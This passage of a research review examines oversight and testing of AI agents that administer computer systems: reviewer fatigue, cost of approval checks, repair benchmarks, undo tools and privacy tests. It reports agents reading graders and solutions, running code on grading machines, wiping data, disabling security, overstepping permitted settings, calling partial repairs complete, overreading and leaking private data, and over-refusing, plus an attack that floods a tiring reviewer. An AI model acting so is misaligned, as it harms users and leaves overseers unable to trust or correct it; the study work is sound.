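where F is a number between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's worked example, finance and engineering are both part of operations, so their branches meet at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Operations and the legal department meet only at the top, and the distance is 0.875.

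One agent can influence another, in this theory, if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The theory records that influence if the greatest distance between the actions involved reaches a threshold that the organisation has chosen. Parisel then sets three conditions for least autonomy:

- No agent holds actions that lie further apart than a fixed limit, counting those of every agent it can influence.
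- The organisation has explicitly authorised each recorded influence.
- No two agents combine powers that should stay separate, as when one can influence the agent that approves its access.

An organisation with dozens of agents could use this method to find dangerous combinations before it switches anything on. The method is little help with the mail server's disk. The distance measures how far apart two resources are, and Parisel says explicitly that it does not measure how severe an operation is. For example, reading a mailbox and deleting it are at distance zero because both operations concern the same mailbox. Parisel also tested the method only on an invented company.

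### Supervisors who lose the skill they need

An engineer whose agent handles the routine nights has to work only on the nights when it fails. Bainbridge described the same arrangement in automated plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the controls and take over in an emergency. She argued that automation made both watching and taking over harder.

Skills deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator who has spent a year watching a machine may be inexperienced by the time it fails, and taking over from a failing system needs more skill than ordinary work. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

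Someone who takes over also needs to know what the system is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. An engineer called at 3 a.m. has a summary written by the agent instead.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Also in 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described the spread of jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

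Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose that for six months the agent compresses logs whenever the disk fills up. The fix works each time, so no engineer notices that the mail store is growing by 20 gigabytes a month until there are no logs left to compress. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent could come closer to this by reporting, each time it acts, how often it has applied the same remedy and how much longer the remedy will work.

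To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. An IT department could have engineers fix every tenth incident by hand and restore a backup each quarter, though this would use some of the labour that the agent saved. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people would so rarely have to intervene.

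Not all of this applies to computer administration. A proposal to delete old mail can wait while the engineer thinks, whereas a chemical process keeps changing. The half-hour limit is also less relevant than the loss of skill, because an engineer who receives an explicit request isn't watching a dial for hours. Bainbridge's doubts about checking a computer's decisions apply more directly. She argued that a person can't verify in real time the decisions of a machine that is faster and takes more factors into account, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the agent proposes to delete 40,000 messages, the engineer won't read them. She can judge a rule, such as "mail over seven years old from closed accounts", but needs another way to confirm that the messages fit it.

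### What each check can catch

Verify-before-acting means that the agent, a person or both check the target, effects and authorization of a change before the agent makes it. A check after the change can add protection, provided the damage can be undone.

A self-check finds mistakes about the state of the machine. Before compressing the logs, the agent can confirm that it has the right folder and enough free space. The common program gzip writes the compressed copy before removing the original, so it can fail on a full disk. Before deleting mail, the agent can list what it would delete and confirm that last night's backup finished. These checks take seconds. But if the agent has misunderstood what a folder is for, it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks.

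A human approver is better at catching errors of purpose and authority. The engineer may know that the company's lawyers want all mail about a certain contract kept, even if no file on the server says so. She is less likely to spot a wrong path in a long command, especially if the agent's summary describes what the command is meant to do.

Checking the result after an action can reveal errors that nobody predicted. If the agent deletes a log file that a running program still has open, Linux doesn't release the space, and checking the free disk space again will reveal this. Bainbridge recommended that most checks be on the effects of actions, because these checks don't depend on how someone produced the effect. She was discussing machines that catch human errors, but her reason also applies to an agent that knows a dozen ways to remove a file. However, a later check needs a visible symptom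 and a way to undo the action. A server that has lost half its stored mail will still deliver a test message, and a rollback can't recall an email that has already been sent.

### When a check pays

Any check takes time or money, so it is worth making only if it prevents enough damage. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, and L the loss if it is. Let d be the chance that the check catches a wrong action, and c the time or money it takes. Because checks also block some correct actions, let f be the chance of blocking one, and B the resulting loss.

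Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. With one, the organisation always pays c. It still loses L if the action is wrong and the check misses it, which adds p·(1−d)·L on average. If the action is right, the risk of blocking it adds f·(1−p)·B. The check therefore pays if

p·L > c + p·(1−d)·L + f·(1−p)·B,

which simplifies to

**d·p·L > c + f·(1−p)·B.**

Whether the agent should ask before acting depends heavily on L, the loss if the action goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an engineer catches 60 per cent of its errors, and each request takes $3 worth of her attention. She never blocks a correct action, so f is 0. For a restart that would cost $200 if it went wrong, asking her prevents an average loss of 0.6 × 0.02 × $200, or $2.40, which is less than the $3 cost of asking. For a deletion that could cost $200,000, asking prevents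 an average loss of $2,400. Asking is worthwhile when L is more than $250.

Asking for approval costs more at 3 a.m., because someone has to wake up. If it costs $100, the break-even loss rises to about $8,300. A botched compression would cost far less, as would an unnecessary enlargement that added $600 to the year's bill. With these numbers, the agent should compress the logs or enlarge the disk without asking, and should delete mail only with approval. A standing cap on the size of the new disk would keep the possible loss small.

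Wrongful rejections strengthen the case for not asking about minor actions. Suppose the half-awake engineer rejects one correct compression in twenty, and each such rejection costs $400 in delayed mail. That adds 0.05 × 0.98 × $400, or $19.60, to the average cost of a request.

Unnecessary requests can also make necessary ones less effective. If constant prompts reduce the engineer's chance of catching an error from 60 to 10 per cent, asking her about the deletion prevents a loss of only $400, which is $2,000 less than before. Asking is still worthwhile. But suppose a hundred restart requests caused that decline. They took $300 worth of her time and prevented at most $240 of damage, so they were a net loss even before counting the weaker check on the deletion.

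Reducing L, the loss from an error, may achieve more than improving the reviewer. If the agent moves old mail to a separate disk, and someone confirms the deletion a month later, an error might cost $500 to put right. Even if nobody approves the agent's actions at night, the average loss is then 0.02 × $500, or $10. With immediate deletion and an alert reviewer, the average loss is $1,600, because she misses 40 per cent of the errors. This comparison assumes that someone notices the missing mail within the month.

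Two checks together catch more errors than either alone if they miss different ones. If an agent's self-check caught half of all errors and an engineer then caught 60 per cent of the rest, the two would catch 80 per cent. The figure will be lower if the engineer relies on a summary that repeats the agent's misunderstanding.

In practice, nobody knows p for an agent's next command. An average also treats a rare large loss the same as frequent small losses that add up to the same amount, although a single $200,000 loss might close a small firm. L should include harm to the people whose mail disappears, which may never appear in the organisation's accounts.

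### A reviewer with limited capacity

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines as requests accumulate. Turan started with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the others go to a person.

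If the reviewer were perfect, the guard should send her almost every action, because Turan treated letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and even some low-scoring actions were dangerous. A stronger language model improved this only slightly.

The simulated reviewer is perfect only at first. She catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20 per cent. With ℓ as the number of requests so far, her reliability is

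r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 80 per cent reliable at the 35th request and 20 per cent reliable from the 65th onwards. Sending her more actions helps at first, because fewer dangerous ones run without review. Eventually the additional requests tire her so much that they do more harm than good.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she reviews everything |
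|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. But two-thirds of this list is still at least 80 requests, so even within the model, the result supports dropping only the least risky third. The best share is probably this high partly because 83 of the list's 125 actions are dangerous by Turan's labels. An administration agent runs mostly harmless commands, so its best share would presumably be much lower.

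The order of requests matters too. In the model, only earlier requests tire the reviewer, so she would be least tired for the most dangerous ones if she saw them first. But an agent in the middle of a repair can't arrange its requests that way. Proposals that can wait until morning could go into a list with the deletions at the top.

An attacker can exploit the reviewer's decline by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this for a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard sent her 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When the guard sent her 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, and by about 250 it succeeded as often as under the stricter guard. The simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer, but the more lenient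 guard has a higher threshold and so is more likely to let such an action run without review.

Reviewers may disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the list in three roles, and the pragmatic one marked 87 actions as safe while the cautious one marked 45. Fleiss' kappa for the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Real administrators might agree more or less than that, but they would probably also disagree about a command's p and L.

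Turan acknowledges that the decline in safety follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. No people took part, and the capacity, the two-point decline and the 20 per cent floor are all assumptions. The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake while fresh and never recovers after a break. An organisation therefore can't use this table to set its own limit on requests. It would need to measure its own reviewers, or at least start from experiments with real approvers, which a later section covers.

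## Tests of agents that run and repair computer systems

The formula for when a check is worthwhile depends on p, the chance that the agent's action is wrong. Researchers have begun to measure something close to p by deliberately breaking computer systems and having agents repair them. They usually score the whole repair, which can take dozens of commands, so the results show how reliable an agent is over an incident rather than how likely its next command is to be wrong.

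### How a repair test works

Most of these tests run on Kubernetes, software that spreads an application over many machines and restarts parts that crash. Each part runs in a small unit called a pod, and administrators control the pods with the command `kubectl`. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 problems built on such systems.

For each problem, a program installs an application, such as a hotel booking site, simulates customers using it and then injects a fault. An easy fault is a wrong port number that cuts off one service. In a harder one, requests between services time out after 50 milliseconds and are retried up to 30 times, while customers send 3,000 requests a second. A short burst of processor load makes every request time out, and the retries keep the site overloaded long after the burst ends.

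The agent has half an hour and can search the metrics and logs, trace individual requests and run any `kubectl` command. It typically runs about 19 to 28 read-only commands before it changes anything. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model compares with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's judgements matched a human expert's 95 per cent of the time. When the agent reports that it has finished the repair, a program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

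Clark and colleagues also ran every problem with added noise, meaning small disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Every agent's diagnoses got worse. The agents tended to focus on the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the noise they were investigating.

### The scores so far

Two earlier tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench, introduced live systems of this kind. ITBench has 94 scenarios, and according to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), the first agents succeeded in only 13.8 per cent of its site reliability tasks. That figure is now out of date. Clark and colleagues also point out a flaw in ITBench's scoring, which counts a fault as repaired when the alert clears. An agent that restarts pods in a loop can therefore pass 8 of 18 repair problems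 without fixing the defect.

On SREGym, Claude Code did best overall with Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6. It got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7 per cent of runs without noise and 53.7 per cent with it.

The newest results come from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which sets 20 tasks on three applications: an imitation of the workplace chat service Slack, the shop software Saleor and the business system Frappe ERP. Ten combinations of model and harness made 3,000 attempts. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, had a pass rate of 64.3 per cent. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent, but with 20 tasks and three attempts at each setting, the gap is well within the margin of error. Across eight models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest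 raised the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

These percentages can't be read as a trend, because each new test is harder than the last. They also rarely come with a human score for comparison. One exception is DBA-Bench, a test of database repair. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of its scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent. Those administrators were specialists, and a part-time administrator in a small office might do much worse.

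A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a successful repair. In SREGym, agents that had correctly identified the fault failed to repair it in 11 to 32 per cent of cases. Agents with a wrong diagnosis repaired the system in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, either by applying a familiar remedy for the symptom or by trying again when the problem persisted. An engineer who approves a restart because the agent's explanation sounds right is therefore judging only the diagnosis, not whether the restart will work.

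### Whether the tests penalise harm

An agent could clear a full message queue by deleting the messages, and most of the early tests would have counted this as success if the service recovered. The main tests of live repair differ considerably in what they check:

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Separate check for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 | Every service is running | None |
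| ITBench | 42 on site reliability | The alert has cleared | None |
| SREGym | 90 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | None |
| InfraBench | 12 | Weighted share of checks passed | On some tasks |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | Service recovers and the repair is safe | On every task |

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents root access to machines with faults such as a degraded disk array or a crashed database node. The paper reports results for 18 combinations of model and harness. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code, had an average score of 89.2 per cent but completed only 28 of 36 attempts perfectly.

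Agents passed 91.5 per cent of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 per cent of checks on whether the repair would last, and 38.9 per cent of checks on whether the agent had cleaned up after itself. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure shows a weakness on those tasks but can't be used as a general rate.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' commands for danger. It flagged 27 of 16,511, which is a minimum because many logs were missing. Three were destructive shortcuts, including deleting live database files and wiping a machine to make it rejoin its cluster. Two others switched off a security system across seven machines because one of its profiles was interfering. A flagged command lowers an agent's score only if the damage also causes a check on the final state to fail.

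The other 22 flags were for agents probing the test itself. One ran the grading program and read the results, and another downloaded the published solution. In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent ran its own code on the grading machine. Such behavior makes the scores less trustworthy, and it is the kind of overreach an employer would worry about on a real network.

Incident-Arena is the strictest of the five tests. After the agent says it has finished, a program monitors the service under fresh traffic for three minutes. The program also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, confirms that protected data are intact, and checks that the agent changed only what the task permits. The attempt fails if any of these checks fails.

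In 448 attempts (about 15 per cent), the agent changed a setting outside the permitted list. Most of these settings were in a different part of the system from the fault. The checks are hidden and the instructions are short, so some agents may have had no way of knowing that a setting was off limits. A careful administrator would have asked, but the test gives the agent nobody to ask. Vague instructions seem to be a problem elsewhere too. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work overstepped a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs.

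These tests do little to measure restraint. Apart from some cases in AIOpsLab, every task contains a fault, so an agent never gets credit for looking at a healthy system and leaving it alone. An autonomous operator that answers alerts at night will need to do this often, because it will get many false alarms.

### Where self-checks go wrong

Half of the agents in Incident-Arena took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59 per cent of those attempts passed.

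About half of the rest failed because the agent stopped too soon. It declared success while a backlog was still draining, or it left behind duplicate records that the fault had created. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after it had fixed the problem. In 38 attempts, for example, it repaired a limit on database connections and then raised the limit above the allowed maximum.

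More frequent checking didn't help. Among attempts with the full remedy in place, those with nine or more further read-only checks passed 52 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those with fewer than five. This doesn't mean that checking does harm, since agents probably check more when they are having trouble. But repeatedly reading the status page doesn't replace waiting to see whether the service holds up under load.

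On tasks with several faults, agents often repaired only some of them. They reported 549 of 595 such partial repairs as complete. An organisation that marks incidents as resolved based on the agent's closing message would have closed nearly all of these with faults remaining.

An agent can cause damage just by inspecting a system. One InfraBench task involves a damaged SQLite database whose recent changes are kept in a separate log. Opening the database can make SQLite process the log and discard data the agent needs for the recovery. In 13 of the 18 combinations, agents opened the database before copying the log at least once. A harness that classifies inspection as safe would have allowed this without requiring approval.

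### Requests that look routine

An agent told to tidy a project or install a package may run a script that does more than its name suggests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, tested how agents handle this with 11 small projects. In each, a common command such as a cleanup or a code formatter also deletes or overwrites files it should leave alone. In three projects, the agent can see this by reading one short script. In others, the harmful step is behind several layers of scripts or in a program without source code.

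Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 projects. In the other, it took the program apart, worked out what the program would do and asked the user. GitHub's Copilot also failed in ten. Google's Gemini failed in nine, and in the other two it never managed to run the command. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission every time, but only because its sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, had blocked the command. Its request showed the command but not the hidden effects, so a user could easily have approved it by mistake.

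All the agents failed on the three projects with a single readable script, except that Codex asked its uninformative question. The projects had 10 to 26 lines of code, so the agents could have read them first in seconds. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may be more careful, but the result shows that an agent that can read a script may not do so.

A larger test, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 300 desktop computer tasks in which the instruction was harmless and the danger appeared only during the work. For instance, an agent might have to forward a document that turns out to contain passwords. Agents saw the screen and operated the mouse and keyboard. Most did harm in more than 90 per cent of tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in 73.0 per cent. The scoring was strict, counting a task as harmful if even one of three runs did harm.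 The models are also about a year old, and few of the tasks resemble server maintenance.

Agents did much less harm when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious. The agents refused mostly in the first few steps and rarely reconsidered after that. A self-check that examines only the user's request would therefore miss much of the danger. An agent needs to check again when it learns something new, such as what is in the document it is about to send.

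Dividing the work between agents, with one model planning and another carrying out the steps, raised the harm rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 92.7 per cent. Ding and colleagues found that the separate steps concealed the purpose of the whole task. This complicates the six cyber security agencies' advice to divide work among agents with different rights. Separate rights still limit what each agent can damage, but someone has to keep track of the whole task.

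### Undo and retry

If agents can't reliably spot a mistake before making it, the next best option is to make it reversible. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a system for repairing cloud services. The system has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing the repair, and a fixed scheme determines which agent acts next.

STRATUS's central rule is "transactional no-regression". In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. STRATUS treats an attempted repair similarly. It checks whether the alerts have cleared, the system is healthy and the application still works. If the attempt has failed, the undo agent restores the earlier state and the repair agent tries something else. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes this as rolling a failed repair back to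 a safe state.

STRATUS might first raise the memory limit of a service that keeps crashing. If the crashes continue, it restores the old limit before trying another fix, such as correcting an address in the configuration. Without the undo, each failed fix would stay in the system and make the next diagnosis harder. An engineer called in after four attempts would have to find the original fault among four new changes.

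Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS's repair success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench. In SREGym, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate without noise, 78.5 per cent, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo-and-retry. When its diagnosis was wrong, it made 3.8 attempts on average, twice as many as when the diagnosis was correct, and still repaired the system about 62 per cent of the time.

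STRATUS's repair rate fell to 61.1 per cent with noise, while Claude Code with the same model stayed at about 76 per cent. Temporary disturbances may make good repairs look like failures, causing STRATUS to reverse them, but nobody has tested this explanation. Four researchers worked on both STRATUS and SREGym, so an independent trial would be useful.

The rule protects only what its checks measure. It would not undo a repair that frees storage space by deleting old backups, because the alerts would clear and customers could place orders.

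### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built undo into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. After studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files (covered in a later section), they concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably predict what a command will do. Their filesystem, YoloFS, lets commands run and then shows what they did.

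Every command the agent runs accesses the computer's files through YoloFS. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original as it was. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it. The agent sees these staged changes and can continue working, but the actual files have not changed yet.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If an agent runs a formatter and sees that two documents are missing, it can go back to the previous snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened.

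The agent can't apply its changes to the real files itself. When it finishes, the user reviews the overall result and either commits it, which applies the changes, or discards it.

Reading needs different treatment because it can't be undone once an agent has seen a secret. When a command tries to open a file that the user has set no rule for, YoloFS pauses, names the file and asks whether to allow it. The user can allow or refuse that one access or set a rule for the future. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. The rules apply to files, not command names, so an agent can't get around them by opening a forbidden file with a different program.

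Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code the same 11 projects with YoloFS in place, and this time it noticed the damage and undid it in eight. When a tool meant to look for errors in code deleted two files, Claude Code judged this unusual and undid the deletion. In the other three projects, it saw the changes but treated them as part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code considered normal. The original files were still safe, because the changes stayed staged until a user accepted them.

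The improvement from none to eight is large, given that the agent received only a list of what had changed and no extra instruction to look for damage. But the projects contained at most 41 lines of code, and two missing files stand out in a short list. A system update can change thousands of files, which would make the wrong one harder for an agent or an administrator to find. No people reviewed the three remaining cases, and changes that look reasonable to the agent may well look reasonable to a person.

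A second experiment covered 112 routine tasks, each with one operation such as copying, moving or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99 per cent of them with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. With YoloFS, it needed an answer from the user 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Codex had a 100 per cent success rate and 0.4 interruptions per task both with and without YoloFS. These counts include only interruptions that the user had to answer before the agent could continue, so they leave out the review at the end. YoloFS thus moves some of the user's work to a point when there are concrete results to look at. On a build of the Linux kernel, its main overhead was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

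The design of YoloFS suits coding better than server repair. A programmer can test staged code before committing it, but a running web server reads the real files, so an administrator's staged correction to its settings has no effect until someone commits it. Databases have the opposite problem, because if the agent tells a running database to delete a table, the database program makes the change outside the staged view. YoloFS covers only files, and its designers leave other systems to other tools.

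### What no undo can reverse

Undoing a bad change restores the machine's state, but much of the harm happens elsewhere. A leaked password can't be taken back, so the administrator has to replace it and find out where someone may have used it. Restoring the old configuration also doesn't recover orders that failed during an unnecessary restart.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy other people's work. If an agent damages a mail server at 3:00 and someone restores the 2:55 snapshot at 3:40, the restore undoes the damage but also deletes 45 minutes of incoming mail. YoloFS avoids this for files by keeping the agent's changes apart from everyone else's, but most production systems don't separate changes this way.

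For these reasons, a sensible harness would let the agent experiment freely with staged files but stop it before it sends, publishes or pays for anything.

### What simulated systems leave out

A test needs a known fault and a repair known to work, and real incidents provide neither. Clark and colleagues tried to make tests more realistic with 13 problems involving failures that the older tests lacked. Without noise, the three strongest agents got both diagnosis and repair right in only 15 to 28 per cent of runs. In one problem, a disk intermittently failed to read data. STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application every time, and neither proposed examining the disk. Thirteen problems are too few to give a precise success rate, but organisations most need help with rare faults like these.

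Tests with simulated customers can miss damage that takes time to appear. The simulated customers send steady traffic and a program counts the errors, so damage shows up within minutes or not at all, whereas a real customer may discover a month later that an invoice is missing. Real systems also have staff who make changes while the agent is working and sometimes know things that aren't in the logs.

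Some models can tell when they are being tested. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fu and colleagues removed obvious clues from their own instructions, but an agent may still recognise a test and behave differently than it would on a company's servers.

Dependencies that nobody wrote down are the hardest to simulate. The largest application in Incident-Arena has 47 pods, all installed from files that the researchers control. A server that a company has used for ten years may have a payroll job that reads a folder once a month, and the only person who knew about it may have left. Gao and colleagues interviewed operators at three university computing centres partly to learn about such unwritten requirements. One of their tasks reproduces a real incident in which a network no longer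 trusted a server after it was rebuilt. The operators considered such an incident open until someone removed its marker. Many agents restored the data flow, but an agent removed the marker in only one of 54 attempts.

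## Tests of whether agents keep out of private data

The repair tests mostly score what an agent changes, not whose data it reads while it investigates. Other tests cover what agents read and pass on, but they are set in offices, personal apps and medicine, so they are only indirect evidence about system administration.

### Opened, passed on or revealed

Suppose an employee complains that a supplier's emails arrive hours late, and an agent with access to the mail server investigates. It opens her mailbox and reads several messages, including one from her doctor. It copies them all into a support ticket that the company's email provider can read. In its closing report, the agent says only that a spam filter was delaying mail. The agent has opened data it didn't need and passed it on, but the report contains none of that data.

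This agent would pass a test that checks only its closing report. Checking its outgoing messages as well would catch the ticket. To catch the needless reading, researchers need a record of everything the agent's tools returned, and they have to judge what the job required.

Tests that check only an agent's final answer easily miss private data that the agent sends out through a tool. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked agents to check a support queue for exposed personal data and draft the findings for review before notifying anyone outside. The agents sent three external notices anyway, and two of them included the findings. In *ToolMinimize* (2026), the average tool call contained 5.9 sensitive items, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. For example, agents put medical details into travel and workplace queries.

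### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from, so secrecy alone doesn't determine whether sharing is wrong. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass.

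The employee asked for help with a delay in the doctor's email, and the headers show where the delay arose because they list the servers the email went through and when. Reading them is within the norms of running a mail system. Reading the body gives the administrator medical information that the doctor sent to the employee in confidence. The administrator could reasonably send the headers to the email provider to get the fault fixed, but sending them to the employee's manager would be improper because they show that a clinic is writing to her.

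The administrators' code of ethics limits access to what is necessary. Contextual integrity also covers who receives the information and on what terms, which makes it harder to test. Someone has to write down the norms for every case, and reasonable people may disagree about them.

### Needless reading without any pressure

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether agents read personal data they don't need. They wrote 1,182 cases with synthetic records in 16 fields, such as healthcare, finance and customer support. Before running any agent, they listed the minimum data each task required, counting an item as needed only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. They then checked whether anything the agent's tools returned included personal data outside that minimum.

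One task needs two blood sugar results from a patient's record. The agent can request only those two fields or all fields, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address. In other cases, an agent might open a spreadsheet with the same name as the document it needs, or load a full history when the user asked for today's readings. Nobody in these cases attacks the agent or urges it to read more.

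All ten agents took data they didn't need. The rate ranged from 6.8 per cent of cases for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.2 3B is a small model and completed only 54 per cent of the tasks. Agents that completed more tasks generally took more unneeded data. GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, completing 86 per cent of tasks and taking unneeded data in 21 per cent. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

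An agent can later disclose private data that it didn't need to read. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the agent's tools and asked a question designed to draw out private information. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed protected information in 88 per cent of the cases where it had taken unneeded data. Few users would ask such pointed questions, but the data was still accessible after the task.

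Convenience probably explains some of the needless reading. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether agents choose more powerful tools than a task requires. One of its email tools counts the messages in a folder, but the agent must specify the folder and the account. Another summarises the whole inbox and needs no further details. On the command line, it is similarly easier to print a whole file than part of one.

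### Silent access to patient records

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave medical agents a tool that returns a patient's identity details, such as name, address and passport number. The tool's description restricted it to tasks that explicitly required such details. Of the nine tasks, five needed only clinical and laboratory data, including one on staging kidney disease, and four needed the restricted tool, such as verifying a date of birth. Lee and colleagues ran 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patients, varying the privacy policy in the prompt and the wording of the user's request.

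The identity details were false values that the researchers could search for in the agent's final answer. If an agent called the tool but none of the values appeared in its answer, the researchers counted this as silent access.

A test that examines only answers can't detect when an agent looks up private data but doesn't mention it. A good answer about kidney disease, for example, will omit a passport number whether or not the agent looked it up, so only the record of tool calls can show whether it did. Three models still made unnecessary calls under the strictest policy, and between 48 and 93 per cent of those calls, depending on the model, left no trace in the answer.

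DeepSeek V4 Pro made needless tool calls in 24.4 per cent of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8 per cent and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5 per cent. These figures exclude trials in which agents were told to use every tool. Most of the needless calls came when users applied pressure. With a plain request, the rate was only 0.3 to 1.3 per cent across the three models. When the user claimed, without evidence, that all tool calls had prior approval, it was 43 to 76 per cent. An administration agent that works from support tickets will see many claims of approval, some of them true, so it needs a way to check them.

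Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless calls. GPT-5.5 made them in about 0.5 per cent of trials when the prompt contained no privacy policy, and in none when it did. But when the prompt told Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid identity details unless strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4 per cent of the calls its tasks required.

When given plain requests, the medical agents read private data they didn't need far less often than the agents in PrivacyPeek. This may be entirely because the two studies used different models, but they also arranged the data differently. Lee and colleagues put identity details behind a separate tool with a warning, while in PrivacyPeek private details were often in the field or file next to the one the agent needed. Mailboxes and logs are more like PrivacyPeek's records, since they mix private lines with useful ones.

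Marking data as confidential may not help much. In PrivacyPeek's cases with such a marking, five of the ten agents disclosed noticeably more under later questioning than they did in the other cases, and three disclosed noticeably less. The marked cases involved different tasks, though, so the marking may not have caused the difference.

### What agents send to other people

Wang and Zhang ran agents on six real open-source services, including email, team chat, a calendar and a shared knowledge base, filled with invented records. Agents built on five models each attempted 389 tasks and had to find the relevant records themselves. The tasks contained 1,175 facts that the agents were supposed to protect. The agents came across 79.2 per cent of these facts while reading. In 46.8 per cent of tasks, the agent's final action, such as an email, disclosed at least one protected fact. This share ranged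 across models from 33.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 58.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 79.2 per cent includes reading that an agent could hardly avoid, because a protected fact could be in the same message as the information it needed. Some search tools also returned the text of messages along with the matches, so an agent could read private data just by looking for the right record. The leak rate relies on a panel of three language models to decide what counted as a leak, and nobody has checked their verdicts against human ones.

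*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested only what agents send. Its test, AgentCIBench, gives the agent the contents of a user's personal apps and a request, such as sending a colleague a status update. In each of the 117 scenarios, the message must include some items and leave out others. The agent receives all the data at the start, so the main test can't show whether it would have opened more data than it needed.

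Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and average leakage was 67.9 per cent. The results for four of them show how little an agent's usefulness reveals about its discretion:

| Model | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
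| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

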